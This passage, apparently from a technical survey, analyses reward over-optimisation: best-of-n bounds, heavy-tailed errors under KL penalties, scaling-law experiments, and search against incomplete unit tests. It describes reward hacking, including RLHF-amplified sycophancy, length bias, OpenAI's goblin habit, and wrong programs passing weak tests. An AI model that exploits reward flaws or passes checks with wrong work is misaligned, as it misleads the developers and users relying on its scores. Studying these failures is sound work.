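None of the four curves turns more than once. Khalaf and colleagues present this as a general theorem: as n grows, the average true reward under best-of-n either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point. They replace each score with its rank u, the fraction of the base model's outputs that score lower. Ranks are evenly spread between 0 and 1, and the winner of n independent draws has rank density n·uⁿ⁻¹. (This requires that no two outputs have the same score.)

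The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose the true reward is 1 for ranks from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.9 to 0.99, and 0 elsewhere. The average true reward is then 0.5ⁿ + 0.99ⁿ − 0.9ⁿ. It falls from 0.59 at n = 1 to 0.37 at n = 3, rises to 0.71 at n = 25, then falls toward zero, so it changes direction twice. The proof applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with n.

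The conclusion does hold if the true reward itself turns at most once as the rank increases. Write r(u) for the average true reward at rank u. If r is smooth, the rate at which the average true reward changes with n is

∫ r′(u) · (−log u) · uⁿ du, taken from 0 to 1.

The factor −log u is never negative, so the integrand at each rank has the same sign as the slope r′(u). As n grows, uⁿ shifts the weight toward high ranks. If r rises up to some rank and falls above it, the integral can change sign at most once, from positive to negative. In the example with normal distributions, the chance of being correct rises until a score of 2.8 and then falls, so the condition holds and the accuracy of best-of-n has a single peak as n grows.

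When it holds, a developer who can measure the true reward on a sample of outputs can stop searching at the first peak, because there is no higher one further on. Khalaf and colleagues build a tuning method on this. But the guarantee applies to only one distribution of outputs at a time. Different prompts can have their peaks at different values of n, so the average reward over many prompts may rise and fall several times.

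### How much can best-of-n lose?

Huang and colleagues bound the loss without assuming any particular distribution of scores. They compare best-of-n with some better distribution of outputs, q, and define the regret as the average true reward under q minus the average true reward under best-of-n. Two quantities determine the bound. The first measures the base model's coverage:

C = Σ q(y) · q(y)/p(y), summed over all outputs y.

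C is the average, over outputs drawn from q, of how many times more likely each output is under q than under the base model p. A small C means good coverage. If the base model is correct 1% of the time, and q returns only correct outputs in proportion to their base probabilities, then C = 100.

The second quantity is ε², the reward model's mean squared error on outputs from the base model. If R is the highest possible reward and n is large enough compared with C, the regret is at most of the order of

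R · C · log(R/ε)/n + √(n · ε²).

The first term shrinks as n grows because a larger batch is more likely to contain something as good as q's outputs. The second grows because selection can raise the reward model's average error. Best-of-n makes each output at most n times as likely, so the mean squared error on the outputs it returns is at most n times ε². The average error is at most the square root of the mean squared error, so it is at most √(n · ε²).

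With R = 1, C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the reward model is typically off by about 1% of the scale. Ignoring constant factors, the two terms are equal at n ≈ 280, where each is about 0.17. At n = 10,000, the second term reaches 1 and the bound no longer guarantees anything.

Huang and colleagues construct problems where best-of-n does lose about √(n · ε²), up to logarithmic factors, so the bad upper bound isn't just the result of a weak proof. They also show that even with the best choice of n, the regret of best-of-n shrinks only as ε^(2/3) in the worst case. A more elaborate method from the same paper achieves regret proportional to ε, which is much smaller when ε is small.

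With an exact check, ε is zero and the second term vanishes. The first term then needs care, because it contains log(R/ε), which becomes infinite. Huang and colleagues prove another bound that avoids this, using the largest value of q(y)/p(y) over all outputs, C_max, instead of the average. Once n is at least C_max, the regret is at most of the order of

R · exp(−n/C_max) + √(n · ε²).

Setting ε = 0 leaves only the exponential term. Let P be the chance that the base model is correct in one attempt, and let q return only correct outputs, in proportion to their base probabilities. Then C_max = 1/P and the term becomes exp(−nP), which for small P is almost the same as the (1 − P)ⁿ in the previous section.

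The theorem's guarantee depends on whether the reward has any error, not on whether it is programmed or learned. A test suite that wrongly accepts one output in a thousand has ε² = 0.001 if rewards are 0 or 1, so the second term applies to it too. A neural network with no errors would get the same guarantee as a proof checker. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues, 2025) likewise finds that a sampling method's loss depends on coverage and on the verifier's trade-off between accepting correct outputs and accepting incorrect ones.

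Sriraman and Block object to Huang and colleagues' use of squared error, because doubling every score changes the squared error but not which output wins. They also argue that when people supply only comparisons, it's unclear whether a numerical true reward exists. They instead measure the win rate, which is the chance that the chosen output is better than a random output from the base model, with ties counted as half. Their measure of error, e, is how often the reward model and the true reward rank a random pair of base outputs differently.

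By this measure, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Over-optimisation is still possible because the error term in the bound, n · e · log(1/e), also grows with n. The two papers disagree about how good best-of-n is at the best choice of n, but they agree that it can get worse when n is larger. If the reward model ranks every pair correctly, best-of-n always returns the best output in the batch, however inaccurate the numerical scores are.

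The right measure for an application depends on how much harm a bad output can do. The win rate counts a slightly worse answer and a disastrous one as equal losses. That may be reasonable for comparing chatbot replies, but it would hide a rare, very harmful failure.

### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

A common precaution is to penalise KL divergence from the base model, on the theory that the reward model accurately scores the outputs of a model that stays close to the base. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that this can fail completely. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

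The score is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is the error. The result depends on whether the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of a score exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t. If they are, then for any target M and any positive KL limit, however small, some steered distribution stays within the limit and has an average score above M.

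The construction takes the outputs whose score U is above some high value t and raises their total probability to c/t, where c is a constant. This adds at least about c to the average score. The KL divergence is roughly (c/t) · log(1/P(U > t)). When the score distribution has a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases.

Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. Raising the probability of scores above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1% adds about 15 to the average score and gives a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. Raising the probability of scores above a million to one in 100,000 also adds about 15, but with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail, where the chance of a score above t is e⁻ᵗ, either change would add about 10 and give a divergence of about 10 nats.

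In the second case, the steered model behaves like the base model 99.999% of the time. If V has a light tail, its average therefore barely changes, and the enormous average score comes almost entirely from very rare outputs with huge errors. "Catastrophic" here means that the true reward ends up no better than the base model's, though not necessarily worse.

This proves that such distributions exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty β, the score and the KL divergence would more likely both grow without limit, and the true reward might improve. They are more worried about methods that hold the KL divergence at a target value. For a heavy-tailed score, the tilted distribution from the first section doesn't exist for any β, because its normalising constant Z is infinite.

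Kwa and colleagues also consider accepting only outputs whose score exceeds a threshold, which is close to what best-of-n does for large n. This method can fail in the same way as a KL penalty. If the true reward V and the error X are independent and X has a sufficiently heavier tail than V, the average true reward of accepted outputs returns to the base model's average as the threshold rises, because an output with an extreme score is then most likely an ordinary output with an extreme error. If the error's tail is light enough and V has no upper limit, the average true reward instead grows without limit, as in the table at the start of this section.

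That good result requires the error to be independent of the true reward, V. Suppose V follows a standard normal distribution. Outputs with V between −1 and 1 get an error with standard deviation 2, while all others are scored without error. Neither V nor the error has a heavy tail, and the error averages zero at every level of quality. But the highest scores come almost entirely from outputs with V of at most 1 and large positive errors. As the threshold rises, the average true reward of accepted outputs approaches 1 instead of growing without limit. In this example, mediocre outputs have more variable scores, much as incorrect outputs can in the model of Yano and colleagues.

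Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The scores were mostly close to normally distributed, although one set from random text was ambiguous. They also searched for text that the larger model would score extremely highly. A language model that produced the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would raise its average score by only about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13 nats from the original model. So heavy tails probably don't explain the over-optimisation already seen with models like these. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and quality are not independent in practice. However, they tested only two models and searched a tiny fraction of possible texts.

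In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) recommend more cautious selection when the reward has a heavy tail. Yano and colleagues add that a heavy tail in the overall scores isn't necessarily harmful. If correct outputs account for the extreme scores, best-of-n keeps improving.

Limiting the score to a fixed range prevents the catastrophic case, but it can create other errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading program whose reward is profit. Real gains and losses are heavy-tailed, so if the reward is limited to a fixed range, the program has no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. A fixed range also doesn't prevent ordinary over-optimisation. The earlier example with deceptive outputs uses only three different scores, and best-of-n still fails more than 99% of the time at n = 5,000.

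## What have experiments found when a learned reward is optimised hard?

Checking whether the true reward falls under heavy optimisation is expensive because it takes many human judgements at each level of optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of people. They called it the gold reward model and defined its score as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on the gold model's choices, then optimised against a proxy and recorded both scores.

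The gold model has 6 billion parameters and comes from InstructGPT, OpenAI's project to train GPT-3 to follow instructions. The proxies range from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. A GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters generated pairs of answers, and the gold model always labelled the one it scored higher as better. This gave 100,000 comparisons, 90,000 for training the proxies and 10,000 for testing them. Gao and colleagues then optimised against the proxies using best-of-n, with n up to 1,000 and later 60,000. They also used PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for training language models on a reward.

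### The two curves

With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. To describe this, let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, and let R(d) be the average gain in gold score, on a scale where gold scores have a standard deviation of 1. For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues fitted

R(d) = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning

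R(d) = d(α − β log d).

The coefficient α describes how quickly the true reward rises early in optimisation, and β describes how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both coefficients depend on the method and the proxy.

The best-of-n curve has slope α − 2βd, so it peaks at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). If α = 2 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats. For large n, the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to log n − 1, so the best n is about e⁵, or 148.

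| n | KL (nats) | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 1.67 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 1.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.32 |

Ten samples give five-sixths of the best possible gain. The gain declines slowly after its peak, and it would take about 24 million samples to lose all of it.

The reinforcement learning curve has slope α − β − β log d, so it peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.72, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, and the gain there is 1.36. The curve returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence of its peak, compared with four times for the best-of-n curve.

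Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it predicted the results of their later experiment with 60,000 samples well. Neither this formula nor the one for reinforcement learning comes from a theory, and both must fail somewhere. The reinforcement learning curve is infinitely steep at d = 0. The best-of-n curve falls without limit, but real best-of-n eventually settles on the possible output with the highest proxy score, which has a finite gold score.

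*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extends the result to methods that train a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reinforcement learning formula fits these methods well when GPT-4's judgments are used as the gold standard. But a quadratic in d, the formula used for best-of-n, fits about equally well, so the experiment gives little evidence that the formula for training needs a logarithm.

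### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models reached higher gold scores. β fell smoothly as the number of parameters grew, roughly in line with its logarithm. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every proxy, so a larger reward model delayed the decline in gold score but didn't speed up early progress.

More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons left the gold score unchanged, while training once on 8,000 different ones raised it substantially.

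Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measured the effect of data on a larger scale, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and n up to 8,192. As the number of comparisons M rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak gold score grew in line with √(log M). This is very slow, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises √(log M) by only 41%. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explains 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, log M explains 99.0%, and √M explains only 80.3%. The results therefore barely distinguish √(log M) from log M, but they rule out much faster growth.

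Aouad and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that the gain cannot exceed roughly the smaller of √(2K) and √(2 log M) standard deviations, where K is the KL divergence. The full bound also depends on how much of the data is relevant to a given prompt. They conclude that the KL limit should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Their proof that this much gain is achievable uses an ideal proxy, which makes the best possible estimate from the comparisons. Optimising an ideal proxy harder never lowers the average true reward, so the theory explains why gains stop. It does not explain why they reverse, which requires the kind of error described in the previous section.

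Gao and colleagues found that a 1.2-billion-parameter model and a 6-billion-parameter one peaked in gold score at almost the same KL divergence, so the more capable model did not exploit the proxy sooner. The larger model started from a higher gold score and gained less. They compared only those two sizes, though, and a later experiment gave a different result. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained models to write stories, with language models as judges and a 32-billion-parameter judge as the gold standard. When the judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict, a writer with 4 billion parameters peaked at about step 320 and one with 8 billion at about step 130. When the judges gave only a verdict, larger writers did better and showed no such early decline.

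In the 2022 experiments, a KL penalty, the usual precaution, raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but not the gold score. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on their training settings. Raychev and colleagues got their best gold ratings with the weakest penalty they tried, which suggests that the stronger penalties kept the model well short of its peak gold rating.

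Collecting fresh comparisons during training should help more. Suppose a developer divides the distance d into k equal rounds and trains a new proxy before each one. If the coefficients stay the same and the distances add up, the reinforcement learning formula gives

R(d) = d(α − β log d) + βd log k.

In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.5, four rounds would raise the gain at d = 2.72 from 1.36 to 3.24. Gao and colleagues didn't test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the rounds become very short.

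### How good is the gold standard?

One of the prompts in the 2022 paper is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, the winner was a sentence about a tornado, with a higher proxy score (0.90) and a lower gold score (−0.34). The gold scores seem sensible for these two answers, but the winner at n = 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, and its gold score was 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer.

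A synthetic gold reward measures how far a small reward model's errors lead away from a large model's scores. It misses the large model's own errors and the cases where people prefer an answer that only looks good. Gao and colleagues name the second of these as their main limitation. Their gold model and proxies also share an architecture and may share mistakes, in which case the experiment would understate over-optimisation. The shape of the curve is probably more general than the fitted coefficients, since it has appeared with other models and tasks, but the coefficients are not a sound basis for choosing a safe n for human preferences.

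### Search compared with training

Under both best-of-n and reinforcement learning, the gold score rose and then fell, and larger proxies and more data helped. But reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the output and to over-optimise it. KL divergence measures every change in the model's behaviour, including changes unrelated to the reward. A developer therefore can't use the KL divergence at which best-of-n peaks as a limit for reinforcement learning.

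The proxy score is a better scale for comparing the two methods. They look similar when plotted against it, although reinforcement learning starts with a wider gap between proxy and gold scores and then reaches a higher peak gold score. Training is therefore not simply the more dangerous way to use the same reward model.

Best-of-n sampling and training differ in what happens after the optimiser finds a flaw in the reward model. If a best-of-n batch contains a bad output that the reward model scores highly, one user gets a bad answer, and the next prompt starts again from the same base model. Switching off the search removes the problem. In training, a high-reward output changes weights that the model uses for every prompt, so similar outputs become more likely on other prompts, and later training can reward those too.

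Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a model small enough that they could compute every probability exactly. The model answers 64 multiplication questions, and a program accepts the right answer and one chosen wrong answer to each. Before training, 12.8% of accepted answers were wrong. Training reduced this share to 2.5% when each question had a different accepted wrong answer. When all 64 questions had the same one, the share after training averaged 16.0%, although it ranged from 2% to 56% across the ten runs. With a learning rate three times as high, the share rose by 60 percentage points. Giving each question its own parameters removed the effect of sharing a wrong answer.

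This happens because rewarding a wrong answer on one question makes the model more likely to give it on every question, while rejecting it makes the model less likely to. Training therefore tends to spread flaws that earn a reward on many prompts and can suppress those that earn one on few. The experiment used a faulty program as its reward, but a learned reward model's bias toward long answers would apply to nearly every prompt, so training would tend to spread long answers too.

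OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins more and more often. OpenAI traced much of this to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this reward scored outputs with creature words higher than outputs without them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, however, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it. OpenAI had also reused some of the model's outputs as training data, which reinforced the habit.

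In Li and colleagues' experiment, a flaw that few prompts rewarded would have disappeared, because the other prompts penalised it. Rewards for other kinds of conversation probably didn't penalise goblins, so nothing discouraged the habit.

### Why DeepSeek avoided neural rewards for reasoning

Because of this risk, DeepSeek-AI used only rules to reward R1-Zero, its first reasoning model, as described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). A program compared mathematical answers with the key, ran code against tests and checked the output's format. The company used no neural reward model for reasoning, whether for final answers or separate steps. It explained that such models had proved "susceptible to reward hacking during large-scale reinforcement learning", and that retraining them would have taken more computing and complicated the process. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024,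 a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

DeepSeek did use learned rewards for R1, the model it built for general use. It trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, since no rule could score ordinary conversation. It used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because longer training with them could lead to reward hacking. A graph in the paper's supplement shows the helpfulness reward rising while performance on Codeforces, a programming competition site, falls.

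The graph is weaker evidence than it looks. The reward model was trained to judge helpfulness, not competitive programming, so some of the fall may come from training a model for one purpose and testing it on another. The graph also doesn't show what would have happened with a reward model trained to grade mathematics. DeepSeek's decision to use rules where they existed was still sensible, because it had answer keys and tests for its reasoning problems and would have gained little by replacing them with a reward model's estimates.

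### Which errors get exploited

Length is the most familiar bias in reward models, which often score a longer answer higher whether or not it is more helpful. Gao and colleagues mention that in other experiments their optimised models wrote very long answers when people would have preferred short ones. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) treats length as one of five style biases, alongside others such as the number of paragraph breaks.

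Some of the preference for longer answers is justified. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites 2025 research by Hu and colleagues in which longer answers scored higher when the extra words carried information, and later work in which the effect levelled off after about 100 tokens. A correction that removed every link between length and score would therefore discard useful information. In the 2024 experiments on direct preference training, correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

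Confident wording also raises the score. If a reward model scores hedged answers lower, optimisation favours confident ones, even when the facts are uncertain. Agreeing with the user, or sycophancy, can raise the score too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models on questions where each had given the right answer the highest score. When the prompt included a user's suggestion, all five showed a statistically significant bias toward agreeing with it, though the four newer models did much better than the oldest. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) took prompts that contained a user's mistake and sampled 64 replies that agreed with it and 64 that corrected it. For a considerable share of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score, so optimising harder for the reward on those prompts would reinforce the mistake.

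These features are linked. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes an experiment by Beigi and colleagues in which a model trained to exploit either length or sycophancy also became worse on the other. In the paper's own data, however, sycophancy is associated with shorter answers, so the direction of the link varies. The paper mainly argues that correcting one bias can redirect optimisation toward the others. DeepSeek matched the lengths of preferred and rejected answers and shuffled their order before training its helpfulness model, and still reported reward hacking.

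Some exploits are apparent only across many answers. In one of the story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, 94% of the outputs at the model's peak began with the same line, and the gold judge rated them highly. A judge that compares two stories for one prompt can't detect that an opening is repeated across prompts.

### Do benchmarks predict resistance to over-optimisation?

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed test. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is one such test, with 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, the reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, scores on this test had a correlation of 0.87 with results from best-of-16 sampling on seven other tasks.

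That is a strong result for light selection, but it gives little evidence about what would happen with thousands of samples. Best-of-16 moves at most 1.8 nats from the base model, less than half the distance to the peak in the worked example.

The results were less clear for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues trained a model with 17 of the reward models. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor results, but reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced similarly good results. Some of the highest-scoring reward models did badly because they were built from a different model than the one being trained, or had learned from different prompts. Malik and colleagues also reported the best checkpoint from each set of runs, which is reasonable for a developer who can identify that checkpoint but hides any later decline.

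Other comparisons are less favourable. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can match individual users' preferences. Its rankings correlate only weakly with the models' results (0.26 for best-of-n and 0.37 for PPO), while the correlations for two older benchmarks were between 0.03 and 0.14.

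Raychev and colleagues tested the question most directly, because they followed the gold rating throughout training. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate on the fixed test at every size. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that gave only a verdict trained the better writer. Their writers also lost fewer rating points after the peak, an average of 60 compared with 130. Even among versions of one reasoning judge, a version with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later one with 82.3%. Size predicted the writer's quality better than accuracy did, at least for the judges that gave only a verdict. The largest of these, with 14 billion parameters, trained the best 4-billion-parameter writer.

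Gao and colleagues had found weak evidence for the opposite view, that two proxies with the same loss on test data are equally robust to optimisation, whatever their size. Both results can be right. The proxies in Gao's study shared one architecture, one training method and one source of labels, so a lower loss may have meant fewer errors of every kind. The two kinds of judge differed in training method as well as format, and could reach similar accuracy while making different errors.

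The story-writing result also depends on its gold judge, which gives verdicts without reasoning and may favour writers trained by similar judges. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of writer, it preferred the writer trained without reasoning in 42, close to chance. A low benchmark score is a good reason to reject a reward model. To learn how well a high-scoring model resists over-optimisation, a developer has to optimise against it and evaluate the outputs another way, which for stories usually means using people or another learned judge.

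## What goes wrong when a programmatic check is incomplete?

DeepSeek preferred programmed rewards for reasoning because learned ones had proved easy to exploit. But a program can accept wrong outputs too. If the tests for a sorting function include no list with repeated entries, code that drops duplicates will pass. Running the tests again doesn't help, because the same code will pass every time.

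### The ceiling on resampling

Suppose a search draws outputs until one passes the check, and returns that one. Let p be the chance that a single output is correct. Let t be the true-positive rate, the share of correct outputs that the check accepts, and f the false-positive rate, the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts. A draw is correct and accepted with probability tp, and incorrect and accepted with probability f(1 − p). The returned output is therefore correct with probability

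tp / (tp + f(1 − p)).

The number of draws doesn't appear in this formula, so drawing more outputs can't make the returned one more likely to be correct. With t = 1 and f = 0.02, a returned output is correct 98% of the time if p = 0.5, 72% if p = 0.05 and 34% if p = 0.01. The rate is lowest on hard problems because the search draws more wrong outputs before it reaches a correct one, and each wrong output has a 2% chance of passing the check.

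Passing the check multiplies the odds that an output is correct by t/f, the rate at which the check accepts correct outputs divided by the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. That ratio is 50 here. If 1% of outputs are correct before checking (p = 0.01), the odds rise from 1:99 to 50:99, so about a third of the accepted outputs are correct. For 90% of them to be correct, the check could accept only about one in 900 wrong outputs.

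An incomplete check also makes the search look faster, because the search can stop at a wrong answer. *ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the average number of draws until the check accepts one as 1/(tp + f(1 − p)), where p is the probability that a draw is correct, and t and f are the probabilities that the check accepts a correct and an incorrect draw. For p = 0.01, this is 34 draws with the faulty check and 100 with an exact one.

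If the number of samples is fixed at n and the search picks at random among those that pass, the chance of returning a correct output is the ceiling multiplied by the chance that at least one sample passes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves this and extends it to mixtures of several models. For p = 0.01, t = 1 and f = 0.02, the formula gives:

| n | Correct output, exact check | Correct output, incomplete check | Wrong output, incomplete check |
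|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 8.8% | 17.3% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 31.9% | 63.2% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 33.6% | 66.4% |

Iyengar also shows that the incomplete check lowers the success rate by at most nf compared with a check that has no false positives. At n = 10 the two checks have nearly the same success rate, so a small trial can easily miss the problem.

The success rate flattens but never falls, unlike many of the curves for learned rewards. A pass-or-fail check gives all accepted outputs the same score, so a wrong output can't displace a correct one by scoring higher. But the chance of returning a wrong output instead of nothing keeps growing.

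### Checks that return a score

Some checks return a score, such as the fraction of tests passed, and the developer chooses the threshold for acceptance. A stricter threshold usually lowers both t and f. Plotting t against f for every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve.

Dorner and colleagues prove that as the threshold becomes stricter, accuracy approaches a limit that depends on the slope of the ROC curve near f = 0. This slope replaces t/f in the formula for the ceiling. If some correct outputs score higher than every wrong one, the limit is 100%. Best-of-n approaches the same limit as n grows. But if the ROC curve bends downward throughout, best-of-n with the same average number of samples does no better than drawing until an output passes a suitable threshold.

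Accuracy at small n depends mostly on other parts of the curve. On one GSM8K problem, several verifiers gave almost identical best-of-n results up to n = 3 and then diverged. Dorner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any results up to a given n are compatible with an eventual accuracy near 0% or near 100%. Their verifiers were language models that rated answers, but the theorem also applies to programmed scores.

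An ordinary test suite has one t and one f, with no such threshold to adjust. Randomly rejecting some of the passing programs would lower both by the same proportion and leave the ceiling unchanged.

*Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* reaches the same ceiling but stresses the difference t − f, which can mislead on its own. A check with t = 1 and f = 0.4 has a larger difference than one with t = 0.5 and f = 0, but at p = 0.05 only 12% of the outputs the first accepts are correct, whereas the second accepts no wrong outputs.

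### Unit tests with gaps

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Each task comes with a few tests. HumanEval+ and MBPP+, extended versions that other researchers had already written, have many more. Stroebl and colleagues used the original tests as the check and counted a program as correct if it also passed the extended tests. They used at least 200 programs per task and model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. The models dated from 2024 or earlier and included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Code Llama.

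Among programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were more often wrong. For several models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so they could not have caught up with GPT-4o even with unlimited sampling.

Most of the errors were ordinary. One task was to return the positive numbers in a list, and a model wrote a program that also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers. Another program failed on an empty list, and a third was too slow for large inputs. The errors were concentrated in tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of passing programs were correct.

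Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that happen to pass. Iyengar's reanalysis of their data suggests instead that weaker models have a lower ceiling because so few of their programs are correct to begin with. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the share of a model's wrong programs that passed the original tests rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. If 5% of a model's programs are correct and 1.5% of its wrong ones pass, 78% of the accepted programs are correct. If 90% are correct and 31% of the wrong ones pass, the figure is 97%.

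A stronger model's mistakes are probably more often missed edge cases in programs that otherwise work, and a short test suite overlooks that kind of mistake. Current models solve nearly all tasks of the kind behind the 2024 results, so p is high, which makes the ceiling high too. On problems hard enough to make p small again, a newer model's wrong answers may pass more often than an older model's did, so a developer who measured f with last year's model needs to measure it again.

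Learned reward models have a related problem that is easier to correct. Iyengar compared wrong mathematical answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with those from an 8-billion-parameter one. With a fixed threshold, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for 16 of 19 reward models. When Iyengar instead set the threshold separately for each Llama model, so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often for only 9 of the 19, about what chance would give.

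### When wrong answers have a cost

Wrong code that passes its tests may do more harm than no code, because somebody may deploy it. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1, each wrong program that passed a negative value, and a search that found no passing program a value of 0. When the negative value was −4, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models, even if computing was free.

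On a single problem of known difficulty, every further attempt helps if accepted outputs are correct often enough to be worth the risk, and otherwise even the first attempt hurts. The optimal number of attempts becomes finite when the difficulty of each problem is unknown, because each failed attempt makes it more likely that the current problem is a hard one.

When a model retries until a program passes incomplete tests, the remaining tasks are soon mostly hard ones, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. For Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues class 58% of HumanEval tasks as easy, with a measured success rate of 87% per attempt, and 42% as hard, with a rate of 13%. The tests accept all correct programs and a quarter of wrong ones, so an accepted program is correct 96% of the time on an easy task but only 37% of the time on a hard one. After one rejected attempt, the chance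 that the task is hard rises from 42% to 83%, and after two it is 97%.

If the penalty for a wrong program equals the reward for a correct one, the search should stop after two attempts. If the penalty is twice the reward, the search should stop after one attempt, and if it is ten times the reward, no attempt is worth making.

These small numbers depend on the mix of tasks and on how reliable the tests are. For the Code Llama models and Cohere's Command models, false positives rose only slowly with further attempts, so many more attempts were acceptable when wrong answers did little harm. Tests can also be much better than HumanEval's. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs for CodeContests, the competition problems from the earlier coverage experiments, and found that the public tests accepted no wrong programs on most problems but a large share of them on a few. An average f hides this variation,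 since the search can be safe on nearly every problem but still hopeless on a few.

### When the check rejects correct outputs

False negatives, correct outputs that the check rejects, harm a search less than false positives do. If the check never accepts a wrong output, rejecting half of the correct ones only doubles the average number of samples needed. Stroebl and colleagues therefore treat false negatives as a minor problem, which is usually right for a proof checker or a very strict test suite.

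One exception is a check that also has false positives. Rejecting correct outputs then lowers the maximum achievable accuracy, because wrong outputs make up more of what passes. In the example with p = 0.05 and f = 0.02, lowering t from 1 to 0.5 reduces the share of returned outputs that are correct from 72% to 57%.

A check can also reject every correct output for a problem, which makes further sampling useless. Stroebl and colleagues excluded 28 MBPP+ tasks because every program that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, regardless of which model wrote it. The main cause was a bug in the extended checker's comparison function, which raised errors on very large numbers.

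False negatives matter most when there is no second attempt. Iyengar studied a software agent, a model that edits code and runs tools over many steps, on 492 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified. The agent's patches were judged by a language model rather than a test suite. With one attempt per bug, submitting every patch fixed 32.5% of the bugs, while submitting only those the judge rated above 0.5 fixed 25.1%, because the judge also rejected good patches. The best policy was to use no check with one attempt, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. This comparison counts a wrong patch and no patch as equal failures. A team that would have to find and undo a bad patch might prefer the stricter threshold from the start.

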